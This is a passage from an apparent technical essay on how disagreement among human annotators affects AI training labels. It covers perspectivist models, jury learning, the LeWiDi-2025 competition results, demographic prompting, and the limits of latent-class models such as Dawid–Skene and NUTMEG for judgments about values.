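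The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. Non-White members were 2.9 times as common in the 16 juries they could analyse as among the dataset's annotators, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the rest. Some of the changed verdicts may be due to the model rather than the choice of jurors, because the juries and the standard classifier used different kinds of model. Comparing these juries with one that mirrored the dataset's annotators would have separated the two effects.

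### What the tests found

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested whether modelling individual annotators helps to predict the majority label. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. A classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 57.3. The model with separate heads, whose predictions the researchers combined by majority vote, scored 59.5 and took about two minutes longer to train. Training 18 separate models took nearly eight times as long as training the majority-label classifier, and they scored 53.5 because each was trained on only one person's labels.

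The gain in F1 is small and may partly reflect how readily each model flagged posts. The majority-label classifier found 69% of the hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. For the model with separate heads, both figures were about 60%, so adjusting the majority-label classifier's threshold might have closed some of the gap. The separate heads had a clearer advantage in identifying contested posts. The spread of their predictions correlated more closely with annotators' disagreement than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty did.

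In 2025, the third Learning with Disagreements competition tested predictions of both vote shares and individual labels on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four datasets. The table compares the best system with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Vote-share figures are distances from the real shares, on a scale that differs between datasets. Individual-label figures are error rates for irony and inference, and average errors as a percentage of the rating scale for the two rating tasks. Lower is better for all figures.

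| Task | Annotators | Vote shares, baseline | Vote shares, best | Individuals, baseline | Individuals, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 506 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Similarity of two questions, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 3.23 | 0.98 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

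The best systems clearly beat the baseline on three datasets, but many others predicted individual annotators poorly. Across the four datasets, the baseline ranked fifth of eleven entries. On the irony dataset, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the same answer.

The organisers suggest that the irony dataset was difficult because it had so many annotators, but that can't be the whole explanation. The sarcasm dataset had more annotators and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with about 186), yet four systems beat the baseline there. Its six-point ratings may reveal more about a person's habits than the yes-or-no irony labels do. Written explanations from the annotators, which developers usually lack, helped the leading systems make large gains on the two datasets with four annotators.

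The overall winner, a language model called Opt-ICL, was prompted with as many of each annotator's past labels as possible. Removing these examples made its predictions much worse, while removing demographic information made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which also prompted a language model with examples from each annotator. Like the other top three teams, DeMeVa then pooled the predicted votes to estimate the vote shares.

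Pooling has an advantage in the competition that it would lack in real use, because the system is given the identities of the annotators who voted. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a reply ironic, and five of them vote. A model that predicted exactly 60% would still score an average distance of 0.33 on the competition's measure, because five votes split three to two in that direction only about a third of the time. The irony data have about five votes per item, so the winning score of 0.42 is better than it looks. A system can score below 0.33 by predicting how those five people voted, but a developer who wants to know what users in general think has no list of voters to work from.

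*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether language models can predict disagreement without data on individual annotators. The models had to predict how annotators' votes would divide on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. The study compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason about problems that have checkable answers. On items that had divided annotators, the reasoning models matched the vote shares better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. Training on problems with one right answer may therefore make a model worse at predicting disagreement, even though reasoning itself can help. On chatbot preferences, adding five labelled examples to the prompt made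 predictions worse in every comparison. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

Current models may be more useful for finding contested items than for predicting exactly how annotators will split on them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with people who labelled the same texts. In the studies where human labels were more reliable, the models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

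### Scarce labels, new people and spam

Individual models need enough labels from each person. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 82 annotators' labels of emotions in Reddit posts, separate heads beat training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Six annotators had fewer than 100 labels in the training data, and fear, the rarest emotion, appeared in just 1.6% of labels, so 100 labels would include only one or two examples of it. With only the 53 annotators who gave more than 1,000 labels, separate heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

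Embeddings and clusters reduce the problem by sharing data between people. Developers can also choose which items each person labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a finding that a few labels per person on highly controversial items can be enough to beat a general model. This makes sense because an item on which everyone agrees shows little about how one annotator differs from the others. The number of votes per item matters less, so InstructGPT's data, which are mostly single votes from a small team of contractors, would suit a model of individual annotators well.

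A harder problem is that most of a chatbot's users never labelled anything. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested models on people who were absent from the training data, and found that information about annotators gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The 2025 competition didn't test this, since every annotator in its test data had also appeared in training. A developer could ask new users for a few labels, as a film service asks for ratings. Jury learning instead uses known annotators to stand in for the users, which works only if those annotators judge as the users would.

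Critics also worry that perspectivist methods preserve mistakes and spam as if they were opinions. A head trained on someone who always clicks "harmless" will learn to predict "harmless" for every item and add that vote to every verdict. A head trained on random clicks causes less trouble because it should predict about 50% for each of two options on every item, which adds no information but doesn't favour either one.

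Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivists need better ways to check quality. Their suggestions include control questions, like the obvious images in the CIFAR-10H study, and records of how long annotators take. Distance from the average label measures statistical bias, but it is a poor test of quality because an annotator who often differs from the group may know more about the community a comment targets. Even apparent mistakes can have an explanation. For example, researchers found that some Venezuelan annotators mislabelled images because the Spanish translation of a word covered slightly different objects from the English one.

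### What demographic traits add

If people from the same demographic group judged alike, a developer could predict new users' preferences from their traits. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators across five tasks, which included rating how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They trained one version of a language model on the text alone and others on the text plus each annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. They ran each version 30 times.

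When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, their traits improved the predictions, but their identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification numbers alone. For new annotators, traits hardly helped.

This pattern suggests that the model was using traits to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Black woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, those traits identify her. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared a common one. The gains were large for annotators with unique combinations and small or inconsistent for the others. The same effect might explain part of the improvement that Gordon and colleagues got from group traits, because their test also used annotators who had appeared in training.

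The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. One team in the 2025 competition also found nationality and ethnicity useful. Other information about annotators may help more. Fleisig and colleagues note that annotators' social media use and opinions about online toxicity predicted their hate speech labels well.

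Traits can also predict individuals poorly when groups differ. Suppose 70% of one group and 55% of another would call a comment toxic. "Toxic" is the best guess for everyone in both groups, so knowing someone's group wouldn't change the prediction. The gap of 15 percentage points would still matter to a developer who wants to know how each group sees the comment.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compared language models with whole groups. They asked 23 models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, sometimes from the viewpoint of a person with particular traits. When no traits were given, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. Adding a trait tended to bring the predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Giving two traits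 instead of one made this harm worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also warns that extra attributes can reduce agreement with people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a minority is thus a poor substitute for asking members of that minority.

### Scoring without a gold label

Plank points out that most papers proposing ways to learn from label variation still evaluate them against a single correct label, the kind of label that perspectivists criticise. Fleisig and colleagues think this persists partly because a model usually has to produce one output, and researchers have few other ways to judge it.

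A model's score can change with the labels it is tested against. Gordon and colleagues cite their earlier work on a toxicity classifier that had an AUC of 0.95 against aggregated labels, so it would rank a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.73 when the researchers took account of annotators outside the majority.

One alternative is to compare predicted and actual vote shares. On a rating scale, comparing averages isn't enough. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the men nearly agreed and the women were far apart. The earth mover's distance captures this difference by measuring how far one set of ratings must shift to match the other:

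$$D = |P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + |P_3 - Q_3| + |P_4 - Q_4|$$

Here *P*<sub>k</sub> is the share of the men's ratings that are *k* or lower, and *Q*<sub>k</sub> is the same share for the women. The distance between the men's and women's ratings is 1, the same as moving every rating by one point. The KL divergence ignores the order of the ratings, so mistaking a 1 for a 2 counts the same as mistaking it for a 5.

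Another option is to check whether a model is uncertain about the items that divide people. Ni and colleagues use this measure but warn that it isn't enough on its own. If a model predicts 40% support for the comforting reply when the real figure is 60%, its level of uncertainty is right but it predicts the wrong majority.

Researchers can also score predictions against each person's own label. No model can predict these labels perfectly, because people sometimes give a different answer when asked again. On the irony task, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong. Without repeated labels from the same people, researchers can't tell how much of that error a better model could remove.

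A developer who needs a single decision can test how well a model predicts the verdict of a chosen jury. Gordon and colleagues did this for 550 comments, each with ten annotators, by comparing the predicted average rating with the real one. Their model was off by 0.27 points and the standard classifier by 0.41. They attribute the gain to knowing who the ten annotators were, since a few individuals can strongly affect the average of such a small group. The score only measures how well the model predicts a particular jury, so the developer can't use it to decide whether carers should have one seat or three.

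## When latent-class assumptions fail for judgments about values

A latent-class model can estimate accuracy without known answers only because it makes strong assumptions. The four most important are that every item has one true class, that annotators err independently given that class, that each annotator's error rates stay the same across items and populations, and that annotators generally do better than chance. Medical statisticians have long argued about these assumptions, especially independence. Judgments about values can violate all four, sometimes without any sign in the votes.

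### One true class per item

Even in medicine, this assumption has critics. Pepe and Janes object that a latent-class model estimates how accurately tests detect a disease without requiring a definition of the disease. In the journal version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask users for a clear clinical definition and biological knowledge of how each test produces its results. Doctors can often supply the definition, but a developer who asks annotators which reply about dementia is better may have no definition of "better" beyond what the annotators choose.

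A latent-class model produces a "true class" even when its assumptions fail. This class is the hidden division of the items that best explains why annotators agree, which may not be the one the developer intended. Suppose most annotators pick the longer reply whenever the lengths clearly differ. The estimated class may then represent "longer" instead of "better", and annotators who ignore length will appear inaccurate.

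It is seldom possible to tell from the votes that these assumptions have failed. With three annotators and two options, a two-class model usually fits perfectly, whatever the classes represent. With more annotators, a poor fit can show that two classes aren't enough, but we still can't infer from a good fit what the classes mean.

### Independent errors

Pepe and Janes had the results of three hearing tests for 666 people, plus a gold standard that showed who had impaired hearing. They fitted the model to the test results alone and then checked its estimates against the gold standard. The model had overestimated the accuracy of every test.

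| Hearing test | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, actual | Specificity, model | Specificity, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

The model estimated the prevalence of impairment at 54%, when the true figure was 42%. Its probabilities for individuals were also far too extreme. It estimated a 99% chance of impairment for each of the 207 people who tested positive on all three tests, but only 63% of them were impaired. Of the 162 people with three negative results, 23% were impaired, compared with the model's estimate of 1%.

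Turning these probabilities into yes-or-no labels amounts to majority voting, where people are called impaired if at least two of their three tests are positive. This rule wrongly flagged 42% of the people without an impairment (164 of 389) and missed 30% of those with one. It misclassified 246 people in total. The second test alone misclassified 244, so combining all three tests did not reduce the number of errors.

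This happened because the tests agreed too often. If they had erred independently at their actual error rates, all three would have given the same result for about 29% of people, but they did so for 55%. The model treated the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Shared values create extra agreement among annotators in the same way. People who share a religion, a profession or a liking for confident prose tend to disagree with other annotators on the same items. If there are enough of them, the model will treat their shared values as accuracy.

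Pepe and Janes needed a gold standard to show that independence had failed. With four or more tests, analysts often look for the failure using the test results alone. They fit the model and plot the observed correlation between each pair of tests minus the correlation the model predicts. The difference should be unusually large for a pair that shares errors.

Plots meant to detect dependence between tests usually don't identify which tests share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests under 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people with the disease. The plots flagged that pair in 12.1% of datasets, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9%. When the real dependence was stronger,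 the plots flagged the right pair less often and the wrong pair more often.

One of their settings shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so without shared errors any two would have agreed on 82% of people. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model came close, predicting 86%, by overestimating the sensitivity of both tests and adjusting its other estimates to compensate. As a result, it predicted only 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, so their actual 82% looked like a sign of shared errors.

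A developer who used such plots to screen annotators could therefore remove the wrong people. The plots would make two annotators with the same bias look like the best in the team and two independent annotators look as if they had copied from each other. The plots worked in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but in those settings the model's estimates were already about right.

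Checks of overall fit do better because they only have to detect that something is wrong. In the same simulations, the plots flagged at least one pair in 59% of datasets with 500 people and 87% of those with 5,000. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) found that formal tests of fit lack the power to detect important violations at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies.

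We can know that errors are dependent without knowing what form the dependence takes. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that with few tests, different models of the dependence can fit the data about equally well, and that choosing the wrong one biases the estimates. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises this work as showing that ten or fewer tests are typically too few to distinguish the main models.

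One of these alternatives assumes that each patient has a hidden trait, such as the severity of the infection, that affects every test. Another assumes that some patients are such clear cases that no test gets them wrong. Similarly, in annotation, some toxic comments may be more blatant than others, or some may be so blatant that nobody mislabels them. Most annotation projects would struggle to distinguish these explanations because few collect more than ten votes per item.

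### Error rates that stay the same

Medical tests often have different error rates for different patients because severe cases are easier to detect. Koukounari and colleagues note that the standard search for schistosome eggs in stool often misses light infections.

How often an annotator agrees with the consensus depends on the subject of the question as well as its difficulty. Suppose an annotator agrees with the consensus on 95% of factual comparisons but only 50% of moral ones. In a batch that is 90% factual, the model would estimate an accuracy of 90.5% and give each of this person's votes a weight of about 2.3, including votes on moral questions. In a batch that is 90% moral, the estimate would fall to 54.5% and the weight to 0.2. The annotator's votes on factual questions would then have almost no influence, although they are nearly always right.

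Annotators' standards can also depend on whom a comment targets. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that hate-speech ratings differ systematically depending on whether a comment is about the annotator's own identity group.

The same problem affects Hui and Walter's comparison of two populations. An annotator might reasonably tolerate an insult on a gaming forum but not on a forum for bereaved parents. With two annotators and two forums, fitting the model uses all the data, leaving none to detect such a change. With three or more annotators, a developer can fit each forum separately and compare the error rates. A difference would show that an annotator's agreement with the others had changed, but not whose standards had changed.

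### Annotators who do better than chance

The model also has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong, because otherwise the true solution and the same solution with the labels swapped fit the data equally well. When no fact settles the question, being "right" means little more than agreeing with most other annotators.

Suppose that 80% of annotators belong to one camp and 20% to another, and that everyone applies their camp's values perfectly, so members of the same camp always agree. Given enough votes, a model with one true answer per item will always select the majority camp's answer, because it fits the most votes. Members of the majority then appear to be 100% accurate, and members of the minority appear to be accurate only on the items where the camps agree. The table covers the case where the minority's dissenting votes are split equally between the two labels.

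| Items on which the camps differ | Minority member's estimated accuracy | Weight of that member's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | −1.1 |
| 90% | 10% | −2.2 |

If the camps disagree on half the items, the model gives a thoughtful member of the minority the same weight as someone who answers by flipping a coin. If they disagree on more than half, the weight becomes negative, and the model counts the minority's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

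This can lead to absurd results. Suppose the camps differ on every item, and the model, using a prior that keeps its estimates away from the extremes, estimates accuracy at 95% for the majority and 5% for the minority. Five annotators vote on a new item. By chance, four are from the minority and choose B, and one is from the majority and chooses A. Each vote for B multiplies the odds in favour of A by 19, just as the vote for A does. The final odds are about 2.5 million to one in favour of A, even though four of the five annotators chose B.

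The model's estimates of competence now measure conformity, and the label depends only on which camp supplied more annotators. If a developer had recruited from a different website and reversed the proportions, the model would have rated the same people the opposite way.

Sometimes one group of annotators is stricter than the rest. Suppose the majority calls 30 of 100 comments toxic, and the minority calls those 30 and another 35 toxic. The Dawid–Skene model would then give minority members a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%. A "toxic" vote from one of them would only double the odds that a comment is toxic. These error rates describe their behaviour accurately, but in the model their stricter standard counts as a tendency to raise false alarms.

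Whether a developer can detect the camps from the votes depends on how often the camps differ. If they differ on half of the items, members of the minority always agree with one another, whereas annotators flipping coins would agree only half the time. A developer can see this agreement only on items that at least two minority members labelled. These make up 26% of items with five randomly chosen annotators per item, 10% with three, and none with one.

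If two camps of annotators differ on every item, a model that assumes one true label per item fits the data perfectly, so a poor fit can't reveal the disagreement over values. The minority's votes look exactly like those of careful annotators who misread the instructions and swapped the two labels.

### A separate truth for each group

If the trouble comes from assuming one truth, an obvious repair is to allow several. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, introduced a model of this kind that builds on MACE, the model for spotting spammers. As in MACE, annotators either give the true label or ignore the item, but NUTMEG has a separate true label for each group of annotators. If annotator *j* belongs to group *k*, and *T*<sub>ik</sub> is that group's true label for item *i*, the probability that the annotator chooses label *a* is

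$$P(A_{ij}=a \mid T_{ik}) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{ja}$$

Here θ<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's competence, ξ<sub>ja</sub> is the probability of choosing *a* when ignoring the item, and the bracketed term is 1 if *a* is the group's true label and 0 otherwise. The model measures annotators' competence only against their own group's true labels, so both camps in the example would score 100%.

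Ivey and colleagues simulated a noisier version of the two camps. They split 150 annotators into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, gave them 500 items with two possible labels, and kept five votes per item. They varied how often the groups differed and how often annotators answered at random. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other methods that assume one true label per item recovered the majority's labels well, but got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups differed more often. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

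Small groups need many more votes. The next table shows how often NUTMEG found the minority's true label when the groups differed on 20% of items and 10% of answers were random.

| Votes per item | Minority is 10% of annotators | Minority is 20% | Minority is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

A simple baseline for these figures is to assume that the minority always agrees with the majority, which would have been right about 80% of the time because the groups agreed on 80% of items. With a 10% minority and five votes per item, NUTMEG did worse than this baseline. In this case, 59% of items receive no minority votes, so the model has to infer the minority's labels for them from other items. Recruiting more people from small groups would help more than adding votes at random.

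Ivey and colleagues also tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by age, education, gender or race. They trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels and measured how closely the predictions matched the votes of annotators in each group who were not in the training data. For politeness, these classifiers matched the votes more closely than those trained on majority labels, MACE labels or individual votes for every grouping except race. They found no significant differences for offensiveness.

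The politeness result doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering out spam. NUTMEG's classifiers had a separate output for each group, while the ones trained on majority and MACE labels made the same prediction for everyone. The classifiers trained on individual votes had an output for each annotator, but each output had much less training data. Training group outputs on each group's majority label would have isolated the effect of the filtering.

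Ivey and colleagues attribute the offensiveness result to the kind of disagreement in the data. For example, annotators differed over whether friendly swearing is offensive, and the demographic groups didn't capture that difference. NUTMEG's main assumptions are that the developer knows the relevant groups and that each group has one truth. If men and women each split 80 to 20 on swearing, the model will give both groups the majority's label and treat the dissenters in each as less competent. On the dementia question, it could record A as the carers' answer and B as everyone else's, but it would treat the one carer who preferred B as less competent for disagreeing with the other five.

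### Finding the groups in the votes

Researchers can instead infer the groups from how people answer. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists and psychologists developed in the 1980s, originally modeled a single group. An anthropologist might ask villagers which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the local answers, and then use the agreement between villagers to estimate both the culture's answers and how well each villager knows them. The mathematics resembles a latent-class model, but "correct" here means correct according to the culture, so the theory requires a shared culture rather than a fact that is independent of opinion.

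To check for a single culture, researchers run a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that explain who agrees with whom. A common rule of thumb accepts a single culture if the strongest pattern explains at least three times as much as the next one. The two camps would pass this test and count as one culture. If they differ on half of the items, each pattern corresponds to one camp, and the stronger explains four times as much as the weaker (80 to 20). The ratio is higher for any other amount of disagreement. If the camps differ on every item, one pattern explains everything, and the only warning is that the minority's estimated knowledge is negative.

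Later versions of the theory, from 2012 onwards, allow several sets of correct answers and estimate which set each person uses. Also in 2012, Yuandong Tian and Jun Zhu proposed a related crowdsourcing method for questions with several reasonable answers, in which annotators form "schools of thought". The method estimates an annotator's reliability from how many people tend to share their answers, so members of a small school can still look unreliable.

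Cucco and colleagues inferred groups from judgments of racism. Ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. They disagreed widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39, and the number of comments they called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model gives each comment a severity score on one or more scales and assigns each annotator to one scale. Annotator *j*, who uses scale *g*, calls comment *i* racist with probability

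$$\Phi(\lambda_j\,\theta_{ig} - \gamma_j)$$

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, much like the logistic function. The comment's severity on that scale is θ<sub>ig</sub>, λ<sub>j</sub> is how closely the annotator's labels follow that severity, and γ<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's threshold. An annotator with a high threshold calls only severe comments racist. Unlike an error table, the threshold doesn't imply that a strict or lenient annotator is wrong.

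The model estimates the number of scales from the data, and it found two, with a correlation of 0.60. Six annotators used one scale and four used the other. The groups differed most over comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility. All ten annotators had similar social and demographic backgrounds, so a model that relies on demographic groups, like NUTMEG, would probably have missed this division.

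The evidence for two groups is weaker than it may seem. Cucco and colleagues compared a model with correlated scales to one with uncorrelated scales but didn't report how well a single scale would fit. Thresholds varied greatly within both groups, so differences in strictness along one scale might account for much of the disagreement. Ten annotators are also too few to show how common either view is.

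Methods that infer groups put people together when they answer alike, whatever the reason. Five people who all misread the same instruction would form a group with its own "truth", and so would five spammers who always click "harmless". These methods also need many people to label the same items, so they can't work from votes alone when each comparison has only one vote.

### Testing for a single truth

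Before adding more truths to a model, a developer could test whether one is enough. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out that psychologists routinely check whether a questionnaire measures one trait before they add up its answers. They propose a similar check for annotation, which requires annotators to review each other's labels. If there is one truth and some items are hard, the chance that a reviewer accepts a label should depend mostly on the item. If annotators hold different truths, that chance should depend more on who gave the label and who reviewed it, with some pairs accepting each other's labels unusually often.

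Chew and colleagues applied this to 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, explained their answers in writing, and later reviewed all the answers and explanations. The table shows how much each source contributed to differences in acceptance, measured as variance in the log-odds.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the label | 1.16 |
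| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single truth, but their results support this only weakly. The largest source of variation was the reviewer, which may only mean that some people accept almost any reasonable explanation while others are harder to please. The variation between pairs is the most direct sign of different truths, and it was only a quarter as large as the variation between items. It may also be partly due to people accepting their own labels, because in four of the 16 pairs the annotators reviewed their own work.

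Chew and colleagues describe such results as evidence, not proof, of differing interpretations. Two annotators may also accept each other's labels because they rely on the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. The task was very different from a moral question, and how well the check works on moral questions is still unknown.

### When modelling the dependence works

Defenders of latent-class models accept that errors are often dependent but argue that analysts can deal with this dependence. Independence may be a reasonable assumption in some cases. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compares several ways of identifying a genetic variant and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors.

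In other cases, an imperfect latent-class model may still be better than treating one imperfect source as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) reports simulations of five tests, four of which could share errors. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth did. Allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, even when the tests were independent, so the study recommends doing so whenever dependence is possible. By the same argument, a latent-class model of factual labels may be better than treating one annotator's labels as the truth, even if some errors overlap.

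Analysts can do better still if they know which tests share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated data based on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other infections. Models that included the correct dependencies were much more accurate than models that assumed independence, though some bias remained in complex cases with 2,000 patients. Analysts can sometimes identify these dependencies from biology. For example, two of the HIV tests detect antibodies to proteins that provoke closely related immune responses, so we would expect them to err together.

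When analysts don't know which tests share errors, they can include every possible dependence and use a prior that pulls the unnecessary ones towards zero. With 2,000 patients, this method found the one dependent pair in the HIV simulations every time. When four tests shared errors in both infected and uninfected patients, it found only 13% to 15% of the dependencies.

The most reliable remedy is to find out the truth for some items. Koukounari and colleagues simulated studies of 250 people in which 8% had schistosomiasis. Without gold-standard results, estimates of sensitivity could be wrong by as much as 40 percentage points. With gold-standard results for half the people, the specificity estimates had little bias, whichever model they fitted. Results for a fifth of the people also helped considerably. Overall, the choice of model mattered much less than whether there was a gold standard.

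These remedies suit labels that someone can check. Developers could pay experts to verify the arithmetic, code or citations in a fifth of the replies, and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. They may also know why certain annotators would make the same mistakes, for instance because they trained together. But on the dementia question, an expert's answer would be one more opinion, and treating it as a gold standard would mean deciding whose values count before fitting the model.

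Modelling the dependence doesn't avoid that decision. In the earlier example of camps that differ on half of the items, one model gives each camp its own truth. Another takes the majority's view as the only truth and adds a shared error that makes the whole minority wrong on those items. The two models predict exactly the same votes, so no amount of data can favour either one. A biologist can choose between such models by studying how two tests work. For the dementia question, choosing the second model means deciding that the people who would tell the father the truth are mistaken.

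## What a split vote can and cannot reveal

Both of those models assume that the minority would vote the same way again, which may not be true. The four annotators who chose the truthful reply may hold a settled view, may have been undecided that day, or may have had no preference and clicked B because the task required a choice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that one forced choice per person can't distinguish these explanations, however many people vote.

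### Three worlds behind an even split

Suppose half of a large pool of annotators chooses reply A and half chooses reply B. Everyone may be wavering, so that each person would choose A half the time. The pool may instead be divided into two firm camps. Or the annotators may not care, and pick at random because the form has no other option. The votes look the same in all three cases, but two further measurements can distinguish them.

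| World | Votes for A | If each person answers twice | If the form allows "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | Half change their answer | Nobody uses it |
| Two firm camps | 50% | Nobody changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | Half change their answer | Everyone uses it |

A developer should respond differently depending on why the vote split. If annotators waver, it makes sense to average their votes. If they fall into two firm camps, averaging produces a view that nobody holds, so the developer might personalise the chatbot instead. If nobody has a preference, the developer needs a better question or should leave the pair out.

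Saravanan and colleagues describe each comparison with three quantities. Score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and the lack of a strict preference as 0. If annotator *z* could answer the same question afresh many times, *m*(*z*) would be the average score and *a*(*z*) the share of zeros. Then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)]$$

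where the mean and variance are taken over annotators. The average preference, μ, is 0 when the replies are equally popular and 1 when everyone always prefers A. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how far people's own averages differ. It is 0 if everyone has the same inclinations, however weak, and 1 if two equal camps never waver. The last quantity, α, is the share of answers that express no strict preference.

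A forced choice turns every 0 into a vote for A or B. If people without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin, the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so more votes give a better estimate of μ and say nothing about the other two. The theorem gives the exact range that remains possible:

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

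Every combination within these limits fits the votes equally well. τ reaches its upper limit when everyone who has a preference is completely firm.

If 60% of the whole pool would choose A on the dementia question, μ is 0.2. Each person might choose A 60% of the time, which makes τ zero. Or 60% of people might always choose A and 40% always choose the other reply, which makes τ 0.96. Or 20% might firmly prefer A while the other 80% have no preference, which makes α 0.8 and τ 0.16. In that last case, no annotator would prefer the truthful reply, but it would still get 40% of the votes.

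The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, because people without a preference may still favor one reply. If they tend to click on the longer one, for example, we can't even estimate μ from the votes. Suppose 40% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the remaining 20% don't care but all choose A because it is longer. A wins by 60% to 40%, although the two replies are equally popular among people who have a preference.

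### Asking twice and allowing ties

Asking the same people again measures persistent disagreement. Two different annotators, chosen at random, disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two answers from annotator *z* disagree with probability (1 − *m*(*z*)²)/2. Averaging the second expression over annotators and subtracting it from the first gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(z)^2]-\mu^2}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

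If two different people disagree 42% of the time and the same person disagrees with their own earlier answer 15% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.15) = 0.54. A 42% disagreement rate means a 70–30 split, for which τ can be at most 0.84. Just under two-thirds of the disagreement (0.54 / 0.84) is therefore persistent, and the rest comes from people who might answer differently next time.

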